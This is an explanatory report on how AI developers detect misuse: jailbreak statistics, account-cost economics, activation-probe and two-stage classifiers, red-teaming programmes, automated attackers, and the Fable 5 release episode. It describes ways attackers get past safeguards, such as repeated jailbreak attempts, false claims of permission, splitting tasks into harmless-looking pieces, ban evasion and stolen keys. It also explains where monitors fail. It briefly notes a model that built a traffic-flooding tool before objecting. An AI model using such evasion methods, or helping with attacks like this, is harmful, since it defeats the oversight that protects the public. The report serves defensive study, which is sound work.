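A method that fools a detector once may fool it every time, so an attacker's attempts are often not independent. Suppose 1,000 attackers each send 1,000 harmful requests, and the detector misses one request in 1,000 overall. The 1,000 misses could be spread randomly across the attackers, or they could all come from one attacker who has found a jailbreak that always works.

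| | Random misses | One attacker with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attackers who get at least one answer | about 630 | 1 |
| Attackers who get at least 100 answers | 0 | 1 |

At the same miss rate, random misses are far worse than the jailbreak if one answer is enough to do the harm, but the jailbreak is worse if the harm takes 100 answers. The attacker may also post the jailbreak online, which would soon push the miss rate above one in 1,000.

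In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found both patterns in jailbreak data. For any single harmful prompt, repeated attempts succeeded about as often as the formula predicts. But for most of the models, the average success rate over 159 prompts rose more slowly, because some prompts worked so rarely that they still failed after many attempts.

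Repeated attempts made prompt injection much more likely to succeed in a test of an older Claude model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to work, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. One pattern that roughly fits the results is that each attempt has a 7% chance of working in two thirds of situations and no chance in the rest, which would produce 4.7%, 34% and 67%.

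Correlation also makes it hard to learn much from failed attacks. If 6,000 independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.05%, but only for the methods people tried. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) said that 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection guaranteed nothing against somebody with a more sophisticated approach. He still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

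*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the formula to estimate the chance that the worst of *n* future queries will exceed some risk limit. Its test split 7,725 queries (25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals) into a set to learn from and a set to predict. The forecast depends on future queries resembling past ones. That is reasonable for ordinary users, but attackers look for queries the developer hasn't tested.

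### What a new identity costs

Suppose an AI provider flags 99.9% of harmful attempts and closes an account at the first flag. An attacker then needs about 1,000 accounts on average for each success. In general, if each account costs *c* and the provider misses a fraction *q* of harmful attempts, a success costs about *c* / *q*.

A success costs about $1,000 if each identity costs $1, and about $100,000 if each costs $100. A criminal who expects to make $10,000 from a success would go ahead at the lower price and give up at the higher one, even though the detector is equally accurate in both cases.

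Identities that depend only on a phone number are among the cheaper ones to fake. In the year to July 2025, getting a fake account past a text-message check cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute Japan's high price to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification.

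Stolen identities cost more. *Know Your Cybercriminal* (2023) studied a criminal market for profiles that let a buyer impersonate a real internet user. It estimated that about 20,000 profiles sold over 161 days in 2021, at an average of $27 each. A thousand profiles would have cost $27,000 and equalled about eight days of the market's sales.

Defenders can influence these prices. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* found that criminals were using free internet phone numbers to register Google accounts in bulk. The market price of an account fell by 30% to 40% and stayed down until Google began penalising some of the verifications.

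Correlated misses also spoil this calculation, because an attacker who already has a method that works every time needs to pay for only one account. A cost of $100,000 would deter most thieves, but probably not a government or a well-funded group that wants to kill a great many people.

Closing accounts at the first flag would also punish honest users, because the formula for repeated tries applies to false positives too. If the detector wrongly flags a random 0.1% of harmless requests, a user who makes 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of losing their account. Somebody therefore needs to check the flags before the owner acts on them.

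### The argument over human review

In 2023, two AI safety researchers, Aidan O'Gara and Ryan Greenblatt, disagreed about whether such checks could prevent catastrophic misuse. O'Gara had argued for more research on making models resist attack, because attackers could jailbreak the models of the time and a decade of work on adversarial examples had produced few lasting defences. Greenblatt agreed with most of this but thought a company could manage without more robust models. He later expanded his reply into *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

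Greenblatt would guard against biological weapons by removing the most relevant biology from the main model and offering it through a separate, more expensive service that requires a passport. A varied group of AI monitors would score every query, and human experts would read the most suspicious 0.1% to 1%. If they found an attempt to make a weapon, the company would ban the user and tell the FBI.

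Greenblatt assumed that misuse is rare, so almost everything the experts read would be harmless, and the share of queries they can read is in effect the false positive rate. He also assumed that making a weapon takes at least hundreds of queries, though he used 100 to keep the calculation simple. If the monitors put only 5% of an attacker's queries among the most suspicious 0.1%, the chance of catching the attacker within 100 queries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The same formula worked against the defender earlier, but it favors the defender here because the attacker has to go unnoticed every time.

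| Chance of catching each query | 1 query needed | 10 needed | 100 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

O'Gara replied that the plan still relied on automated monitors, and that attacks on detection systems often succeeded in 50% or even 100% of attempts. If a company can't trust its monitors to discard the safe queries, people have to read many more queries themselves. He calculated that reading all 300 queries from a subscriber who pays $20 a month would take a reviewer 75 minutes at 15 seconds per query, which would cost $6.25 at $5 an hour or $18.75 at $15 an hour.

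Reading 0.1% of the queries is much cheaper. Even if an expert paid $100 an hour spent ten minutes on each, reviewing the same subscriber's queries would cost the company about $5 a month, which a specialised service could add to its price.

Greenblatt answered that monitors can fail most of the time and still catch one query in 20. He also suspected that the high success rates came from attackers who could keep adjusting their methods until one worked, whereas under his plan they would be banned before they learned much. O'Gara accepted this about the paper he had cited, but said that other attacks had succeeded about as often against Claude, which already had several layers of defence. As far as he knew, Claude's developer did not ban people for attempting misuse, so nobody had tested the effect of bans. He thought the models of 2023 could probably meet Greenblatt's 5% target, but he worried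 that future attacks, especially ones using images, might get past the monitors more than 95% of the time.

A few percentage points in the detection rate matter a great deal. If the monitors catch 1% of an attacker's queries instead of 5%, and each query is caught or missed independently, the chance of catching the attacker within 100 queries drops from 99.4% to 63%. Correlated misses could let even more attackers through. If the monitors always catch one attacker in 20 and never catch the others, they still catch 5% of queries on average, but 95% of attackers finish all 100.

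Greenblatt recognised that the plan fails if a user can consistently fool the monitors. He hoped to prevent this by using monitors that differ from one another and giving attackers no chance to practise on them. He also proposed having experts in biology and language models practise on a copy built from open models, then try to make about 50 dangerous queries without getting caught. This test measures the right thing, because the 99.4% figure means little until someone shows that the misses are close to independent.

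The number of attackers matters too. If 200 attackers each have a 0.6% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. Greenblatt proposed closing the service or strengthening the checks once the FBI had more than three open investigations. If attackers came one at a time, the chance that one had succeeded before the fourth case would be about 2%. The rule would help much less if they all came in the same week.

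This plan would have to rely mostly on the passport check and the threat of prosecution to deter attackers, because bans alone would not be enough. At a 5% catch rate, an attacker who could carry the answers from one account to the next would lose about five accounts in 100 queries, or $500 at $100 per account.

### When a slow detector still helps

If building a weapon takes 100 queries, a detector that catches the attacker on the 60th is in time. Greenblatt acknowledged that a model might instead help by giving a few exceptionally good answers, in which case between one and 30 queries would be dangerous. He thought this unlikely to help much with bioterrorism but conceded that the argument might depend on whether he was right. If each query had a 5% chance of being caught, someone who needed ten would finish unnoticed 60% of the time.

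He thought cybercrime was closer to spam, because AI would mainly make hacking cheaper. He guessed that a company could keep the damage below $100 million if it let through no more than 100,000 criminal queries, or about $1,000 of damage per query. The company could tolerate many misses, and people might need to read only the most suspicious 0.01% of queries.

The same distinction applies to fixing a detector after an attack. *Rapid Response* (2024) found that the best methods could cut the success rate of a type of jailbreak more than fifteenfold using one example of it. But it warns that this may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can do substantial damage, because the attack used to update the detector has already succeeded.

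How long a developer can take to respond depends on how long the attacker's project takes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might work this out. Hired testers try to get harmful requests answered, and the developer records how many hours each answer takes them. Testers who would have been banned keep their accounts, but the developer adds the time a separate team needed to get a new account. Experts then estimate how many amateurs would attempt the attack, how long they would persist, and how much the extra hours would reduce their chance of success.

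In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless. The risk still took three months to pass the developer's limit, because attackers had a lot of work left to do. A developer who could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would therefore be in time. However, the three months come from example settings, and the simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. Clymer and colleagues leave open what to do about harm that takes only a few days.

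A late detection can also help if somebody can find the attacker and step in. In June 2025, OpenAI's misuse detectors flagged a ChatGPT account, and about eight months later its user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police. The company banned the account but decided the activity did not meet its criteria for an imminent threat.

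The ban did little to hinder the attacker, who used a second ChatGPT account. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this account only after the police had named the killer. The company then promised to detect ban evasion better and to refer more cases to the police. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that OpenAI would have referred the original account under the new rules. Nobody can know whether the police would have prevented the attack, but the detector had given OpenAI eight months to warn them.

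## How misuse classifiers work and how hard they are to defeat

Companies that run AI models on their own servers can check every request and answer. They also train the models to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers often get past that training. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against one of the company's Claude models when it had no other protection. In 2025 Anthropic added *misuse classifiers*, separate systems that block harmful requests and answers, and the success rate dropped to 4.4%.

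### One request, from question to answer

A user who asks Claude how an industrial chemical reacts with water could be a student, a factory's safety officer or somebody planning an attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks such an exchange in two stages.

As the model reads the question and writes its answer, it computes thousands of numbers for each *token* (a word or part of a word). These numbers are its *activations*, and it uses them to choose the next token. An *activation probe* is a very small classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability of harm:

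*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

The *a*s are the activations, and the probe learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* from examples. A total of 0 means a 50% chance of harm.

The probe uses activations that the model already has to compute, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

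One odd token can produce a high total by accident, so the system averages the totals of recent tokens. If 15 tokens each have a total of −4 and one has a total of 8, the estimated chance of harm based on that one token alone would be 99.97%. The average of all 16 totals is −3.25, which lowers the estimate to about 4%.

If the average stays low, the user receives the answer as the model writes it. If it rises above a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a specially trained version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier reads the question and answer together. The system then combines the two totals, weighting the probe's at 55% and the second classifier's at 45%. If the probe's total is 2 and the second classifier's is −3, the result is −0.25, or a 44% chance of harm. The developer sets the final threshold that determines whether the answer continues.

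Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real Claude traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which an alert can steer the model towards a safe reply instead of blocking the output. If the model then refuses or offers harmless help, the classifier's score should fall and the reply can go ahead.

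### Training from written rules

A classifier has to learn from examples of both harmful and harmless exchanges, but real requests for help with weapons are rare. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. The company then generates artificial exchanges from the rules and trains the classifiers on them. It can produce as many labeled examples as it wants this way, but the quality of the labels is limited by the quality of the rules and the artificial exchanges.

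Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score an answer before it is finished. Two answers might begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one gives dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would teach the probe to give that paragraph a 50% chance of harm, because it appears equally often under both labels.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to tokens that the probe already scores as harmful. The weight grows exponentially with the total, so a token with a total of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a total of −4. The probe can then score the opening paragraph as harmless with little penalty, but it incurs a large penalty if it confidently flags something in a harmless exchange.

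To compare designs fairly, the researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT.

### Why two stages cost less

Anthropic's 2025 system used one classifier to check the user's question and another to check the model's answer. The system increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. Attackers also found ways to make the question and the answer each look harmless when read separately. A single classifier that read both together was harder to fool, but it used 50% more compute than the original pair.

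A lightweight first stage removes most of that computation. Suppose the large classifier uses 100 units of compute per exchange and a smaller one uses 33. If the small one checks every exchange and escalates 10% to the large one, the average is 33 + 10, or 43 units, with the small classifier using three quarters of it. Replacing the small classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% cuts the average to about 5.5 units, an eighth of the previous figure. Cunningham and colleagues report almost exactly these proportions.

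The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying anyone, because a flag only sends the exchange to the second stage. But the second stage can't catch a harmful exchange that the first stage misses. Ponte and colleagues' layered malware detector had the same weakness.

Combining the two scores also helps because the probe and the second classifier make somewhat different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges recorded from earlier attacks, their scores agreed less than those of two ordinary classifiers, and the combination caught more than either alone. The idea builds on *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, in which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a probe could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model it protected.

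Google uses probes too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a probe for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. In the two-stage version, requests with low probe scores pass, those with high scores are classified as harmful, and a language model classifies the rest. The language model handled only about 8% of requests, and the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the difference was uncertain.

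Kramár and colleagues had most difficulty with long documents. Suppose a probe gives 50 tokens in a 10,000-token document a score of 0.9 and the rest 0.01. The average is only 0.014, so a probe that averages over the whole document misses the harmful passage. They had more success with probes that looked for the highest score in any short stretch, but they warn that none of their techniques did much to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

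### What 1,700 hours of attacks found

Anthropic pays outsiders to attack its classifiers, which is called *red-teaming*. It gave them eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all of them. An answer counted if it was at least half as detailed as an answer from a model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions a high-risk vulnerability.

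| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer (2025) | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

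Anthropic considers the last design ready for general use. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours. Nobody in the programme found a *universal* jailbreak, defined here as one that got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail.

The new design clearly costs less to run, but it is less certain that it is more secure, because attackers found so few vulnerabilities. At the 2025 design's rate, they would be expected to find between three and four in 198,000 queries. Even if the new design were no better, they would find one or none about 12% of the time, assuming that discoveries are independent. The designs also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic replaced half of the questions along the way.

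The programme's attackers also found no universal jailbreak for the third design, but a footnote reports that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. That result does not apply to the final design, but it shows that passing the programme's test is weak evidence that no universal jailbreak exists.

The final design refused about a third less real traffic than the original design did when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it (0.05% compared with 0.073%). Anthropic reports a larger fall in refusals of harmless requests, 87%, because it compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% measured in the original 2025 trial. Two of the intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

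Most of the remaining refusals are probably mistakes. If 10 exchanges in a million were harmful and the system flagged 500, at least 490 of the flags would be false. The refusal rate of 0.05% is low, and a refused answer harms the user far less than a closed account. But the mistakes are not spread evenly, since the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the ordinary classifiers did.

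A successful jailbreak may also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science with each of two attacks that had got past the 2025 classifiers. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. This difference worried the researchers because it suggests attackers could find methods that do less damage to the model's answers.

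### Probes for agents that carry out cyberattacks

An AI agent can work for hours, and only a few of its steps may be harmful. Alfano and colleagues at the AI developer Reflection AI built a probe for this case and ran it on the company's Beam model. They divided records of agents' work, called *traces*, into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation. An AI judge labelled over a million chunks to train the probe. The probe has about 350,000 parameters. It also has a small memory, so its score for each token reflects what came before.

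They compared it with several general-purpose language models that read the text of each chunk. Kimi K3 was the best of these at the looser of two settings. For the looser setting, the researchers chose thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless traces in one dataset, and for the stricter setting, at most 1%. They then tested both monitors on new traces.

| | Reflection AI's probe | Kimi K3 |
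|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught, 5% setting | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged, 5% setting | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful traces caught, 5% setting | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless traces flagged, 5% setting | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmful traces caught, 1% setting | 80.2% | 64.9% |

At the 5% setting, the probe has a large lead over Kimi K3 on chunks but almost none on whole traces. A monitor catches a trace if it flags any part of it, so Kimi K3 could miss several harmful steps and still catch the trace. The probe was better at finding where the harm occurred, which matters if the developer wants to stop one action and let the rest continue. The probe also flagged more harmless chunks, which explains some of its lead on chunks.

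The comparison also favours the probe because the probe learned from the same AI judge that supplied the test's correct answers, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written policy to follow. On isolated requests, the language models did better than the probe when the researchers allowed few false positives.

The probe first alerted before or during the first harmful chunk in 66% of the 2,828 harmful traces. In 28% it alerted later, and in 6% it never did. A late alert may still stop a long attempt to break into a network, but it can't stop an attack that takes only one destructive command.

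False alarms were much rarer in ordinary programming than in the main test, which included many harmless traces about security work. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless programming sessions, while Kimi K3, which read each session as a whole, flagged 0.03%. But the probe needs far less computing power. With 64 people using the model at once, it reduced the amount of text the model could produce by 4.8%, or by 0.6% if the probe had its own graphics processor.

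Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks by Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. Shade adapts its attacks to the model it faces, and 8.27% of its attempts on Beam had succeeded. The probe flagged most of these, so only 0.56% of attempts succeeded without an alert. At least one attack still succeeded unflagged on 16 of the 88 harmful tasks, down from 77 tasks with a successful attack when there was no probe.

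Shade had adapted only to Beam and received no feedback from the probe, so the replay tested the probe on attacks that weren't designed to evade it. An attacker who could see which attempts the probe flagged would probably do better, but the test didn't measure how much better.

### How long an expert needs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested safeguards for many of the leading developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tried. AISI calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests. Answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

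But the attacks were becoming harder to find. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological weapons. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

Seven hours is little time for someone determined to build a weapon, and the expert could reuse the jailbreak until the developer fixed it. The extra effort matters more for people who would give up after an evening. It also produces more failed attempts for the developer to notice.

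Progress was uneven across systems and subjects. Some recent systems fell to simple, publicly available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to break. The same model could be much easier to break on subjects other than biology, and models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. AISI suggests that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to protect, because a strict classifier turns away fewer honest users. Cybersecurity is hard to protect because a company testing its own network asks many of the same questions as a criminal.

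More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI thinks the effort a developer puts into its defences matters more. Models whose parameters anyone can download were especially hard to protect, because users can remove the models' refusal training and switch off any classifier.

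In 2026, some developers' models were still much harder to jailbreak than others'. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking four models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Attackers who can choose between models will prefer those that are cheaper to jailbreak, so strong classifiers at two companies may mostly send attackers to other companies' models.

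Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. In November 2026, its figures for chemical weapons were 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 95% chance against Neon. Real attempts are usually correlated, so these are rough upper estimates.

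### Automated attackers

Hours of human effort are becoming a less useful measure of how hard these defenses are to defeat, because AI systems can now search for attacks. Reflection AI's automated attacker, which the company used to produce training data, got Beam to carry out 84 of 100 harmful cyber tasks, using at most 256 queries per task.

In November 2026 Anthropic described Anvil, an automated attacker built on Claude. According to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, Anvil found more serious biological jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched them in the other. In one of the human programmes, attackers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a serious jailbreak for only one of eight questions, with weaker ones for three more. Anvil also broke the cyber safeguards in 24 combinations of task and model,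 taking half an hour to three and a half hours each time.

Anthropic aimed to build such a tool by January 2027 and wanted it to match or exceed everything the hundreds of human participants could find together. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says that the company finished early, after comparing the tool with the programmes it ran against its biological classifiers between April and September 2026.

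These results are good news for Anthropic's engineers, who can find and fix weaknesses in hours instead of weeks. They also make the 1,736 hours of human attacks on the January 2026 design less reassuring, since that test included nothing like Anvil. A criminal would need a capable model willing to write the attacks and a way to send them without getting banned. A government with its own models would find the first requirement much easier to meet.

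### Traffic that the classifiers never check

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The error rates measured in red-teaming would not reveal such a gap. Cunningham and colleagues had already warned that software bugs could be as effective as jailbreaks at getting past safeguards, and that developers therefore need to test the whole system, not just the classifier.

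Developers also look for misuse after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates each conversation immediately after responding, noting whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, and how urgently a person should review it. The model has already processed the conversation, so the rating takes little extra computation.

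With Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026 it has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. The percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they leave out any misuse that both missed. A 1% false positive rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms per million conversations, so reviewers need the priority score.

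Self-assessment comes too late to block the answer it rates, so it can't stop an attacker who needs only one.

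## Whether misuse classifiers meet the conditions

A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers has a control point, and attackers can't practise on a private copy of its classifiers. The other conditions are harder to meet, as Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed.

### The Claude Fable 5 episode

On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small number of organisations for defensive work under Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to the public behind two-stage classifiers, after about 1,000 hours of attacks in a public test had produced no universal jailbreak, according to SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public*.

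Narrower bypasses appeared quickly. AISI's testers got malicious answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days, they could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps as an agent, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but they never completed a long attack. The well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator also claimed success. Anthropic replied that Pliny had gotten past some of the model's refusals but not the separate classifiers, and had obtained only public information, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

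On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

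Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Tom's Hardware reports that the government's AI testing centre reviewed the safeguards. Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

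The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. The 99% figure covers only a technique the company already knew about. Attackers couldn't use the bypass while Anthropic worked on the fix, but only because nobody could use the model for 18 days. An email provider probably couldn't suspend service for that long each time spammers found a new technique.

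### The safety margin and the weaker model

Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band the *safety margin*. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and blocks those above 60. A harmful request that scores 75 gets through if a jailbreak lowers its score by 20. If the developer blocks everything above 40 instead, the same jailbreak fails, but the classifier also blocks all the harmless requests that score between 40 and 60.

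The margin for Fable 5 was much wider than for any earlier Claude model. A security researcher at IBM immediately complained that the model rejected even a request to read a blog post, and another researcher said that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Anthropic had conceded at launch that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic's new model is Mythos on a leash*.

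To reduce the harm from these mistakes, Anthropic sends a blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, instead of leaving the user with no answer. The threshold formula for card payments shows why this lets a developer block requests that are less likely to be harmful. Suppose answering a harmful request does $10,000 of damage on average, and refusing a harmless one costs $10 in lost business. The developer should then block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If giving a weaker answer instead of a refusal costs only $1 in lost business, the threshold falls to 0.01%.

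That calculation assumes that Opus 4.8 gives attackers no help. If attackers could do half as much damage with it as with Fable 5, the threshold would rise to 0.02%. One of four hacking groups that CrowdStrike studied did rely mainly on Opus 4.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, but Anthropic's automated attacks got past them far more often than past Fable 5's.

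### How serious is a jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers, Pliny and AISI had all found something, and nobody had an agreed way to say how much each finding mattered. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for cyber jailbreak severity, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating adds up scores on four axes:

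- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum rating. Reviewers cannot lower it, but they can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick fix.

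The draft's main example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

By this standard, the Amazon bypass would probably have scored zero or close to it, since weaker models could do the same work. But if the researchers tried only ordinary flaws, their results don't show whether the technique would also have worked on flaws that only Mythos could find. Anthropic also has an interest in a scale that would have made its own worst episode look minor, although Amazon, which reported the bypass, is helping to write the scale.

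### The harmful answer as a signal

An attacker can disguise a request in many ways but still needs a useful answer, so the answer should remain a sign of misuse. This holds for only some cybersecurity requests, which Anthropic sorts into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, stealing data, sabotaging a power station | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
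| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, studying logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Working ransomware is hard to mistake for anything else. But a security consultant and a criminal may ask for exactly the same exploit. The difference is whether the target's owner has agreed, which a classifier can't determine from the model's answer.

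Cisco Talos, a security research group, studied logs that hackers had accidentally left exposed and found that many had told the model they had permission. Others split a project into pieces that looked harmless separately. In one case, a model objected to a customer's tool for flooding websites with traffic only after building it. The logs may exaggerate how often such tricks work, since someone who gives up after one refusal leaves little record. The logs also concern safeguards in general, not Fable 5's classifiers.

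The signal is therefore durable for plainly destructive requests and weak for dual-use ones.

### Accounts, stolen keys and trusted access

Information about the customer can supply the context that the answer lacks. Suppose one in 50 anonymous customers who ask for an exploit is a criminal, compared with only one in 10,000 security firms that the developer has vetted. The developer could reasonably refuse the first group and help the second, even if their requests were identical.

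Project Glasswing works on this principle. It had given about 200 organisations access to an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic plans a broader trusted-access programme. The main advantage of requiring an identity that is hard to obtain is that a vetted organisation that misused the model would lose something it could not easily replace.

Ordinary accounts offer much less protection. Attackers can defeat phone checks for cents or a few dollars, and the June suspension showed how little Anthropic knew about its customers. Hackers may also reach a model without opening an account. One of CrowdStrike's four groups used Claude through an intermediary in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Cancelling a stolen key cuts off both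 the thief and the company that owns it.

Misuse classifiers meet the identity condition fairly well for vetted customers but poorly for everyone else. Vetting also makes trusted accounts more attractive to steal.

### Labels from outside the platform

Cardholders tell their bank when they see a strange charge, but a company that finds its customer records stolen has no similar reason to tell an AI developer, because it seldom knows whether the thief used a model, let alone which one. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which AI use is known or credibly suspected. The reports name a model in only 119.

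Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says the company finds misuse through its own detection tools and enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources. Outside help often depends on criminals' mistakes. For example, CrowdStrike could study the four groups because all of them had left their servers open. Labels obtained this way come disproportionately from careless attackers, so a classifier trained on those labels may learn little about careful attackers.

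Anthropic now keeps customers' exchanges with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, so investigators can look back at them if a warning comes within that time. If a company takes four months to discover a break-in, its warning will come too late for investigators to review the exchanges involved.

Labels for harmless requests are easier to get, because users complain when the model refuses to debug their code. But attackers can complain too, so a complaint doesn't prove that the user was honest. The labels available for misuse classifiers are more like those available to malware detectors than those available to card issuers.

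### What reports of banned accounts show

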